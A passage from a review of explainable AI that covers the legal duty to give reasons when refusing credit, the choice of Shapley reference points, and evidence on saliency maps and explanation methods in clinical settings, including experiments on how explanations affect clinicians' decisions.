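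The 2023 circular warned creditors against ticking the closest reason on the CFPB's sample forms. For example, if a lender's model led it to refuse someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be accurate enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop they used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, so the Act, the regulation and the commentary did not change. For instance, the rule against ticking the closest listed reason when it is inaccurate still applies, because it comes from the commentary on the regulation's sample forms. The withdrawal did remove the explicit instruction to validate post-hoc explanations. But lenders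 must still give accurate reasons, and it is hard to see how they could be confident of that accuracy without some form of validation.

In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The new rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice duty and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

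The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the rule on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such suit.

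The notice still has two main purposes after these changes. Congress expected creditors to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their credit record or correct a mistake in it. Different explanations can suit the two purposes, as a procedure developed at a large bank shows.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

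Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to select the reasons for a notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name. Several measures of past borrowing might form a single factor called credit history.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
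3. Compute the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score. The score is the log-odds of default, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default, so a higher score is worse.
4. Divide the gap among the factors by their Shapley values, switching factors from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order. With a single profile as the reference, these are called baseline Shapley values.
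5. Name the $k$ factors with the largest values.

Shanklin and colleagues test the procedure on an invented applicant. Delinquency (a record of late payments) adds 3 to the log-odds, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of the credit limit) together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Whichever of these two enters second gets the full 4, so averaging over all orders gives each a Shapley value of 2.

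| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, so the applicant would have no reason to check the utilisation figure. But if that figure were wrong, correcting it would improve the score more than correcting either named factor.

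Ranking factors by the last column would not solve the problem in general. Suppose a model adds 8 to the log-odds if an applicant has either of two defects, and still only 8 if the applicant has both. For someone with both, fixing one changes nothing, so the last column would show 0 for each and neither would appear on the notice. Their Shapley values would be 4 each, and both could be among the main reasons.

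### Which choices the law supports

To find out what the procedure assumes, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite it as a faithfulness metric. Draw a random set of factors $D$, using the same Shapley weights as KernelSHAP, and change those factors in the application to the reference's values. Let $\Delta_D$ be the resulting fall in the applicant's log-odds score, and let $q_D$ be the share of the notice's $k$ factors that belong to $D$. Over all such draws, the metric is the correlation

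$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_D,\, q_D)$$

The metric rates a notice highly if the score tends to fall further when $D$ contains more of the factors the notice names. The procedure selects the notice that this metric ranks first among notices of the same length. A lender that used both would therefore always find that they agreed, but this agreement would not be independent evidence that the notice was right.

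The metric depends on two choices that the law might settle, one of which is the reference. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law supports a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the commentary's first example uses people at or slightly above the pass mark. A nearby reference also helps show applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a profile that has a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, for every feature, which describes a much stronger applicant than the lender requires.

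This is a good argument for preferring a reference near the pass mark, but it doesn't show that the law requires one. The commentary's second example, which compares the applicant with everyone who applied, has the same legal standing as the first.

The other choice is how to divide joint effects, which Shanklin and colleagues find the law does not clearly settle. The rationale for the Shapley rule is that it avoids counting the same effect in full for two factors. That supports the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the score gap. The commentary does not define the term this way or require the notice to quantify anything. The aim of helping applicants find errors counts against the Shapley ranking in the utilisation example, but it doesn't give a rule for every case. Shanklin and colleagues leave the metric's other parts, including its use of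 a correlation, for future work.

Several companies offer other tools for producing notices. Shanklin and colleagues cite tests of such tools by the research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford (2023). Those tests used different criteria to assess the disclosed reasons.

### One applicant with two main reasons

Even when the reference is near the pass mark, the lender still has a choice to make that can change the notice. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and trained boosted trees to predict default. The simulated lender refuses the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. To explain a refusal, Sudjianto and Burakov compute the applicant's baseline Shapley values against each of 50 people who only just passed, then average the results. This divides the gap in the same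 way as at Wells Fargo, but the references are individual records instead of one constructed profile.

In one version, they drew the 50 people at random from everyone who narrowly passed. In the other, they took the 50 whose records were most similar to the applicant's, measured by how often the model's trees sorted both records into the same final branch.

One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53 per cent of a revolving credit limit of 30,809 dollars. Revolving credit is credit that people can draw on repeatedly, such as a credit card.

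| | Applicant | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Share of people with an account 30 or more days late | late | 54% | 100% |
| Age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |

The random group used just as much of its credit as the applicant, so credit use explains almost none of the gap. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so delinquency explains much less of the gap and credit use explains more. The attributions, in log-odds, were:

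| Factor | Against the random group | Against the similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | **1.14** |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Inquiries and new accounts | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The model, the applicant's record and the size of the gap are practically the same in both columns, but the main reason changes from delinquency to revolving credit. A longer list of reasons would not remove the conflict, because revolving credit slightly favours the applicant in the first comparison and so could not appear on that notice.

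Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was especially large, but switching between the two reference groups changed the main reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula for default risk, while keeping the same references, changed it for 7 per cent. In this simulation, the choice of reference group affected the main reason more than the model's errors did.

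Delinquency was the main reason for 57 per cent of refusals with the random group and 51 per cent with the similar group. A lender that monitored only these portfolio totals would see a modest shift, although the main reason would change for almost a third of its refused applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues' argument for a reference near the pass mark applies equally to both groups, because everyone in them had only just passed. The random group is closer to the wording of the commentary's first example, which averages over applicants near the pass mark without selecting those with similar records. A lender that preferred the similar group might have to argue that its results were "substantially similar" to those of an accepted method, which would be difficult if a third of the main reasons changed. The similar group may still be more useful to an applicant who cannot undo a late payment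 but can pay down a card.

The age of the credit file received an attribution of 0.40, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, which most people would expect to help. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built the simulation so that, among heavy users of credit, a younger file meant lower risk. The commentary allows a notice to name "length of credit history" without giving the direction of the effect. Such a notice would be accurate, but the applicant would probably conclude that the history was too short.

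Sudjianto and Burakov group the credit limit, balance and utilisation as one factor because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of them alone would create an impossible record. But a large value for the group does not show whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. Here the applicant owed about twice as much as the similar group on a similar limit, which suggests utilisation. The group's value also does not, in general, equal the sum of the three features' ordinary TreeSHAP values.

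Sudjianto and Burakov also measure how much each factor changes the odds of default once the rest of the record is known, which they call conditional weight of evidence. If people with otherwise identical records default 10 per cent of the time, and an applicant's card use raises that to 20 per cent, the log-odds rise by 0.81. For the applicant in the example, revolving credit added 1.05 to the log-odds and delinquency added 2.01, so both were real signs of risk. But Sudjianto and Burakov stress that these figures are not reasons for refusal, because a notice has to explain the lender's score, which may not match the actual risk.

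### Reasons after a model is retrained

The reasons can change again when a lender retrains its model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) between 0.774 and 0.781.

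For each model, Lin and Wang added up the absolute SHAP values of each of 79 features and ranked the features by the totals. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features, and $S$ measures the spread of the features' rank totals. $W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. $W$ was 0.9775, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.98 between pairs of models.

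Agreement was strongest at the two ends of the ranking. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, and an indicator for an eight-month payment delay in April 2005 came last in all of them. Features in the middle varied much more in rank, and one occupied 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st.

The high overall score is partly due to features that rarely apply. Only two of the 30,000 accounts had that eight-month delay, so the indicator could hardly have had a large total in any model. A notice depends on the top few ranks, and some of these were less stable. The amount paid in August 2005 had the fifth-best average rank, but its rank varied from fourth to ninth.

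Lin and Wang advise lenders to be cautious about using a feature in notices if its rank is unstable. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because they ranked features for each model as a whole and did not compare the reasons given to individual applicants. An overall ranking can stay stable while the reasons change for many people, as happened with the portfolio totals in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. Instability across models also does not make a notice inaccurate, since the law concerns the factors that the lender actually scored.

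### Reasons written by a language model

Some developers have a language model turn the attributions into prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* tests such a system. It combines four boosted-tree models and a neural network, all trained on public data covering 32,581 loan applications. The system merges SHAP and LIME scores and gives the four strongest factors, with their signs, to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 is instructed to explain in two or three sentences how these factors changed the risk.

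The researchers then compared one explanation with the attributions behind it. They checked whether every factor the explanation named was among the four supplied, whether it gave the right direction for each, and whether it mentioned the most important one. The applicant was a 34-year-old renter who earned 92,000 dollars and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system predicted a 94 per cent chance of default.

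| Factor | Attribution | Phi-2's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 (raises risk) | not mentioned |
| Renting a home | raises risk | raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 (lowers risk) | raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 (lowers risk) | raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 (lowers risk) | raises risk |

The explanation failed all three checks. It gave the wrong direction for three of the four factors it named. It also included age, which was not among the four factors supplied, and omitted the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution. The text was fluent and correctly described the applicant as high-risk, so a loan officer might not have noticed the errors.

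The researchers suggest that Phi-2 relied on general ideas about credit, such as that ventures are risky, instead of the numbers in its input. That is plausible for venture loans but less so for income, since a high income usually counts in an applicant's favour. A single case cannot test this suggestion, and the researchers do not use it to estimate how often such errors occur. Phi-2 is also very small by the standards of 2026, so the case is weak evidence about stronger models.

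The audit compares the prose with the attributions, not with the credit model, so an explanation could pass all three checks and still repeat a faulty attribution. Merging SHAP and LIME makes this a real concern, because the two methods rank different features highest. The prompt also left out some of the evidence by including only the four strongest factors, which on average accounted for 72 per cent of an applicant's total attribution.

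Previous default ranked 16th of the 17 features, while the applicant's loan grade ranked second. The researchers explain that the grade is an internal rating that already reflects credit history. A notice based on these attributions, however well written, would therefore tend to leave out past defaults even when they had lowered the grade. Naming the grade instead would probably not be enough, because Regulation B does not accept the creditor's "internal standards or policies" as a specific reason. The lender would have to trace the grade back to the facts that produced it.

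The three checks require few resources, are easy to automate, and would have caught the errors in this case. The researchers recommend running them on every explanation and using a fixed template for any that fails. For an adverse action notice, a lender could use the template from the start, because the commentary requires only the names of the factors.

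## Explanations of clinical predictions and medical images

Doctors usually see an explanation while they are still deciding, unlike refused loan applicants, who receive reasons after the lender has decided. Doctors use the explanation to judge whether to trust a prediction about a patient. Medical researchers often apply two or more explanation methods to the same model for this purpose, and two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether the methods agree.

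### Risk models built on patient records

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, trained a model to predict diabetes from 12 features. They merged 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a US telephone survey about health and lifestyle. The model combines the outputs of a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the model's performance falls.

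| Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 0.24 |
| Permutation importance and LIME | 0.15 |
| SHAP and permutation importance | −0.46 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Kishore and Navaneethan give the highest correlation as 0.11. The p-value they report for SHAP and LIME, 0.737, is consistent with 0.11 but not 0.24, so 0.11 may be the correct figure for that pair. With 12 features, a correlation must exceed 0.576 to be clearly distinguishable from the correlation between two random orders. Both figures are below that threshold, so chance could explain the agreement between SHAP and LIME.

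All three correlations compare rankings for the model as a whole. The LIME ranking, for instance, summarises explanations for 150 patients. The study therefore shows that different methods identify different features as most important to this model. It doesn't measure how often SHAP and LIME give conflicting explanations for the same patient.

The largest conflict concerned high blood pressure, which SHAP ranked first, LIME eighth and permutation importance last. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute SHAP's ranking to interactions with high cholesterol and with a diagnosis of hypertension, which they think LIME's linear fit misses. The interaction with hypertension is doubtful because no patient had real values for both variables. Self-reported high blood pressure came only from the survey and the hypertension diagnosis only from the clinical records, and the researchers filled each missing column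 with a constant.

SHAP may also have explained a different model. In the software that Kishore and Navaneethan propose, SHAP explains only the random forest, which has a negative weight in the combined model. If they produced the SHAP ranking in the same way, part of the disagreement comes from explaining two different models. Sarpong and Commey's first check would reveal this, because it tests whether both methods explain the same output.

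The proposed software warns doctors about any feature whose SHAP and permutation ranks differ by more than three. About 72 per cent of the test patients have no laboratory results, and the software flags 10 of the 12 features for every one of them. Since all these patients get the same warning, it cannot help a doctor decide which patients' explanations to doubt.

*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (Li, 2026) reports much better agreement. Li compared ten kinds of model on 2,169 patients with 15 features, and logistic regression performed best. SHAP and LIME both ranked left ventricular ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) first, diabetes second and age third. Li describes this agreement as 100 per cent concordance and treats it as validation of the explanations. The rankings diverged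 from fourth place, where SHAP put hypertension and LIME put anaemia.

Two random rankings of 15 features would have the same top three in the same order only once in 2,730 times, so the match was very unlikely to be luck. But the two methods could not have differed much on this model. Li calculated each SHAP value by multiplying a coefficient of the logistic regression by the difference between the patient's value for that feature and the average, and LIME fitted a linear model to what was already a nearly linear one. The match is good evidence that the calculations were sound, but we can infer little from it about whether SHAP and LIME would agree on a more complicated model. The coefficients alone would also have shown what this model relied on.

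Li's comparison also used whole-model rankings, averaging the absolute values of LIME's weights over 50 patients. For the one patient whose LIME explanation Li describes in detail, the order of the top three features was reversed, with weights of 0.23 for age, 0.17 for diabetes and 0.14 for ejection fraction. A doctor who relied on the validated ranking would have expected ejection fraction to matter most for this patient.

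*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026) compares explanations across five types of model. The data cover 615 people, of whom 540 were blood donors and 75 had hepatitis, fibrosis (liver scarring) or cirrhosis (severe scarring). For each model, Alalawi ranked 12 features by average absolute SHAP value.

| Models compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
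| Random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM with one another | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Logistic regression with the three tree-based models | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Support vector machine with the three tree-based models | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Logistic regression with support vector machine | 0.70 |

All five of Alalawi's models ranked AST, a liver enzyme, first. The tree-based models agreed much more closely than those in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, where agreement averaged 0.676 for individual cases. Averaging over patients probably explains part of the difference. Alalawi used 50 test patients, and if they were typical of the data, about 44 were blood donors. The rankings may therefore mostly describe how the models recognise people without liver disease.

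The gap between the tree-based models and the other two is hard to interpret for the same reason as in that earlier study. Alalawi used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for the others, so the explanation method changed along with the type of model.

Alalawi also counted how many of SHAP's top five features appeared in LIME's top five. The average was 4.0 for the random forest but only 2.5 for logistic regression, barely above the 2.1 expected from random lists. Li found close agreement for logistic regression, but the two studies made different comparisons. Li compared two whole-model rankings, whereas Alalawi compared SHAP's whole-model ranking with LIME's explanation of one representative patient at each disease stage. The features that matter most for one patient's prediction can differ from those that matter most across all patients, even when the two methods don't conflict.

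Counting shared features also ignores their signs. Alalawi's main example of agreement is cholinesterase, a liver enzyme that SHAP and LIME both ranked among the top features for cirrhosis in the three tree-based models. In all three, LIME gave it a negative weight, so it counted against cirrhosis for the representative patient. The overlap score would be the same if SHAP had given it a positive value.

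### Saliency maps and radiologists' markings

A radiologist can mark where the disease is on a medical image, and researchers can then measure how well a saliency map matches the marking. Patient records do not allow this comparison.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays of patients with collapsed lungs or pneumonia. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether it lay inside the region marked as diseased. They evaluated these predictions with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked pixel scores higher than every unmarked one. For comparison, they averaged all the markings in the training and validation data into a single map and used it for every patient. They also trained separate networks to find the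 diseased region directly.

| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average marking, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, only XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, located the disease better than the average marking, a map that ignored the patient's X-ray. The other seven methods did worse than this map. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate disease if doctors need its location. Such a network gives better locations, but it does not explain the original classifier's prediction.

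They also tested repeatability by training the same type of network twice and comparing the two saliency maps for each X-ray. Their similarity score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no structure in common. On the collapsed-lung images, it ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, compared with 0.98 for the networks trained to locate the disease. Two networks can be equally accurate and rely on different parts of an image, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the explanation method is flawed. Low repeatability is still a practical problem for a hospital that retrains its model, since doctors may see a different map for the same patient.

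In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions visible in chest X-rays. All seven located the conditions less accurately than the radiologists did. One of them was Grad-CAM, which is especially common in medical imaging. It works with the grids of activity $A^k$ in the network's last convolutional layer:

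$$L = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y$ is the score of the predicted class and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds up the results, and keeps the positive part. The grids are much coarser than the image, so the software enlarges the final map, which produces smooth blobs.

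The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located conditions better when the network was more confident. So its maps were least accurate in the cases where a doctor would probably most want help.

Three-dimensional scans seem to be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from three sets of scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 maps highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core. Only one radiologist judged the maps, but since none of the 150 was accurate, a second would probably have reached a similar result.

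The most favourable recent results come from pathology. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) trained three networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using images of tissue patches 96 pixels wide. For 2,847 patches containing tumour, da Silva measured how well the saliency maps overlapped with pathologists' markings, dividing the area covered by both by the area covered by either. Da Silva also tested faithfulness by replacing the most important pixels with the average colour and measuring how far the predicted probability fell.

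| Method | Overlap with pathologists, best network | Faithfulness, average of three networks |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | **0.52** | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three ways to divide the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | **0.61** |
| LIME on square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

GradCAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a grid separately, matched the pathologists best, while SHAP scored best on faithfulness. Da Silva therefore recommends GradCAM++ for routine work and SHAP for research that needs the greatest faithfulness.

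GradCAM++'s lead over SHAP in overlap is uncertain. A significance test found no clear difference (p = 0.12), yet the reported 95 per cent confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.515 to 0.525 for GradCAM++ and 0.453 to 0.467 for SHAP. These results are hard to reconcile in a sample of 2,847 patches. SHAP's lead on faithfulness is better supported, because SHAP also ranked highest in a second test, which started from a blurred image and restored the most important pixels. However, Da Silva did not try other replacement colours in the first test, and such changes altered the ranking of methods in experiments by Tomsett and colleagues and by Picard and colleagues.

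Da Silva measured overlap only for patches that the network had classified correctly, because an incorrect prediction has no marked region to compare against. The results therefore don't show what the maps look like when the network misses a tumour or reports one that isn't there. A comparison with an average marking, like the one Arun and colleagues used, would also be valuable. The labels depend on whether the centre of the patch contains tumour, so a fixed map of the centre might score quite well.

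### Why a map can match the lesion and misdescribe the model

Arun and colleagues' results for XRAI show that a good match with radiologists can mislead. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, as in the randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues. A method passed if its maps from before and after randomisation differed at least as much as its maps of two unrelated X-rays. XRAI failed on both sets of images, even though it had matched the radiologists best. Guided backpropagation passed on both, although it had failed the original check on ordinary photographs.

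XRAI behaved much like a method that mainly traces the visible shapes in an X-ray. Such a method's maps would often match the marked region, look similar for two separately trained networks, and change little when the network's weights were randomized. XRAI's maps did depend partly on what the network had learned, since they matched the markings better with the trained weights than with random ones. Smoothed Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad did worse on this comparison, because their maps for the pneumonia images matched the markings better with random weights.

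Even a faithful map can lead a doctor to the wrong conclusion, because it shows where the network found evidence but not what that evidence was. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs mainly by the tube that doctors insert to treat them. The tube often lies within the region that a radiologist would mark, so a correct map would overlap with the marking. A doctor would conclude that the network recognises the collapse itself, but the network could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not been treated yet. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, make the same point about a map that highlights a kidney, since the doctor cannot tell from it whether the network has recognised a kidney.

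A poor match is ambiguous too. If a network relies on a label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map highlights the label and scores zero for overlap with the lesion. The overlap score depends on both how well the network uses the right evidence and how well the method describes the network, so the score alone cannot separate them.

Da Silva argues that the pathology networks did use the right evidence. Across 15 combinations of method and network, the more accurate networks produced maps that overlapped more with the markings, with a rank correlation of 0.81. According to da Silva, this would not happen if the networks relied on accidental patterns. But there were only three networks, so the 15 combinations contain just three levels of accuracy. An accidental pattern inside the tumour region would also have produced good overlap.

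Saliency maps that match medical criteria can also stop matching them when the images come from a different source. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, most maps for glaucoma patients in the researchers' own dataset highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and their maps no longer matched the criteria. A hospital therefore cannot assume that maps will match the criteria on its own patients' images just because they did on the developer's.

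### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians often like these maps. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly. But a high rating does not show that an explanation improves decisions. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same.

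*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

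Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and explanations than without AI. This gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself as well as any benefit from the explanations. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The explanations contained the information clinicians needed to detect the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Participants saw this and still did much worse, so the failure cannot be blamed simply on explanations that hid the problem. However, the participants were judging written cases in a survey and might look more critically at a prediction about a patient in their care.

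Saliency maps added little in a smaller experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Each surgeon read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, counts the experiment among the most reliable in the field.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
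| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

The map's extra 0.8 points correspond to about seven of the 875 readings and were not statistically significant. The surgeons also always saw the map last, which gave it an advantage because they had had more time to consider the scan. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

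The same review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to alter the prediction, did better than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and greater trust helps only if the prediction is right.

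Experiments that include only correct predictions can make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved diagnosis, but all the AI advice in the experiment was correct. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians follow advice 80 per cent of the time instead of 70, whether or not the advice is right. On a yes-or-no diagnosis, their accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent if the advice is always correct and falls from 30 to 20 per cent if it is always wrong. An experiment with only correct advice would record the ten-point gain, even though the explanation had not helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

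Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by giving clinicians a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which the researchers shuffled the features and their contributions, then showed doctors the resulting explanations without saying they were wrong. If false explanations helped as much as real ones, the benefit would have to come from reassurance rather than information. The test used only ten cases, so it could detect only a large difference.

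Explanations may sometimes help people recover from a wrong prediction. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, their judgements shifted towards the right answer after they saw the explanation of the AI's mistake. Jabbour and colleagues looked for this effect in clinicians and did not find it. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the people, material and task differed. The experiment with clinicians is the better guide for a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

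### Whether validation can do the work of explanations

Results like these support the argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in an individual prediction. To use an explanation, a doctor has to decide whether it makes sense, and usually has only intuition to go on. They recommend testing the model itself thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, as a more direct way to establish that it is safe and reliable. They also warn against making explanations a condition for using AI in medicine.

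Their objection applies only to some uses of explanations. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can examine many cases and test any suspicion by running the model, but a doctor with one patient usually has no time to do this.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that many of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed on the market are black boxes. It warns that a rule requiring explanations for such devices would in practice require post-hoc explanations, with all their faults.

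Cinà and colleagues defend explanations against these criticisms. They agree that explanations cannot replace validation, but argue that hospitals don't have to choose between the two. They think every medical AI system should be thoroughly tested, and that whether it also needs an explanation depends on its use. Software that speeds up scan reconstruction may not need one, but a tool that predicts complications may if doctors are expected to assess its reasons.

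They also argue that validation has its own limits. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, they often include unrepresentative patients, and their results can go out of date. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. This is a good argument, but Ghassemi and colleagues can accept most of it, since it concerns developers examining a model and not doctors judging one prediction.

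The disagreement is about explanations for individual patients. Cinà and colleagues think the criticism applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. In a health record, a feature such as glucose or body-mass index has a clear meaning. If a doctor learns that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as normal, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the prediction.

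That is an advantage of patient records, but it helps only if the attribution is right. In the diabetes study, heart disease ranked last of 12 features under SHAP, fourth under LIME and third under permutation importance. These rankings are for the whole model, but if the methods conflicted in the same way over one patient, a doctor who knows what "heart disease" means still could not tell whether the patient's heart disease had much effect on the prediction.

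Cinà and colleagues reply that doctors already weigh uncertain and conflicting evidence. A scan may suggest an infection while the blood tests look normal, and an explanation could be one more item to consider. The comparison is only partly convincing, because researchers can measure how often a blood test is wrong by following patients until the diagnosis is clear, but an attribution for a real patient has no ground truth to check it against. A doctor therefore cannot know how much weight to give it.

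Critics of explanations also point out that doctors prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. Cinà and colleagues answer that X-ray machines are a better comparison. Only specialists may operate them, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail. They also note that doctors would prefer to understand the drugs as well. Like Rudin, they recommend a simple model where it performs as well as a complicated one. In Li's heart-failure data, for example, logistic regression outperformed all the more complicated models.

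Cinà and colleagues' most important claim is that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of medical AI. A model that is right for 95 per cent of patients is wrong for one in 20, and the overall figure does not show which ones. Explanations would help if they enabled doctors to recognise the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with predictions from biased models and found that explanations did not protect doctors from the models' errors. Better explanations or better training, both of which Cinà and colleagues call for, might change this result. Until an experiment shows that they do, a hospital has better reason to rely on tests of the model with its own patients than on doctors' ability to spot errors from explanations.

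## Proposals for common metrics, reporting rules and standards

There is no generally accepted test that a hospital or bank could use to check or defend an explanation tool. Researchers and regulators have proposed three remedies: a standard set of scores for explanations, a standard report of how an explanation was produced, and a standard process for justifying its use. An organisation could adopt any one of these without the others, but one alone may not be enough. Two banks could report the same faithfulness score for explanations computed against different reference data. A bank could also document every setting of an explanation that doesn't suit its purpose.

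### A standard set of scores

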